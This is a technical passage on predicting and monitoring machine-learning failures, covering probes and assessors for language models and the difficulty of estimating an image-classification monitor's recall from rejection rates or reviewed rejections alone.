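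Developers can also train a model to predict the language model's failures, using its labelled successes and failures on questions with known answers, as ConfidNet does for images. This predictor can be a probe, which is a small classifier that uses the language model's internal values, or an assessor, which is a separate model. An assessor that takes only the question as input can predict a failure before the language model has answered.

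A probe or assessor may learn something specific to its training questions. If most of a model's failures in training came from long arithmetic problems, an assessor could score well by rejecting questions with many digits, but that rule would not help with questions about law. Testing it on more questions from the same collection would not reveal this problem. Developers can get better evidence by testing on whole subjects left out of the training data, using a threshold chosen before they see the answers.

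### Testing a monitor without labels

A monitor m classifies predictions as acceptable or not, and it is right about an input when it agrees with the perfect monitor. It therefore has a scope of its own:

D_m = {x in X : m(x) = m*_f(x)}

Engineers can tell whether an input belongs to D_m only if they have its label, because m*_f depends on the ground truth. Recall, AURC and safety gain are all computed from labelled images, and they describe the monitor's performance on other images only if those images are similar enough. A second monitor to check the first would not help, because its reliability would be just as hard to observe.

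Even a large labelled test set may give only a rough estimate of a monitor's recall, the share of errors it catches, if the classifier makes few errors. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes about 100 errors on 10,000 test images. If a monitor catches 50 of them, its estimated recall is 50%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The same images are enough to estimate the classifier's accuracy to within 0.2 points. Collecting difficult images would provide more errors, but the monitor might catch a different share of them.

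Operators can always see how often a monitor rejects predictions, but the rejection rate is a poor guide to how well the monitor works. On unaltered runway images, the OOD monitor of Dario and colleagues rejected 19.1% of images and the detector was wrong on 20.2%. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected 19.4%, while the detector's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%. In heavy Gaussian noise, the detector's error rate quadrupled, but the OMS monitor's rejection rate rose only from 10.6% to 13.2%.

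Reviewing only the rejected predictions gives a monitor's precision but not its recall. If people check all 106 images that the OMS monitor rejects out of 1,000, they will find 40 errors and 66 false alarms. The other 162 errors are among the 894 predictions that the monitor accepted and nobody checked. The reviewers would have seen the same 106 images if the monitor had missed no errors. To estimate how many errors get through, they would also have to label a random sample of the accepted predictions.
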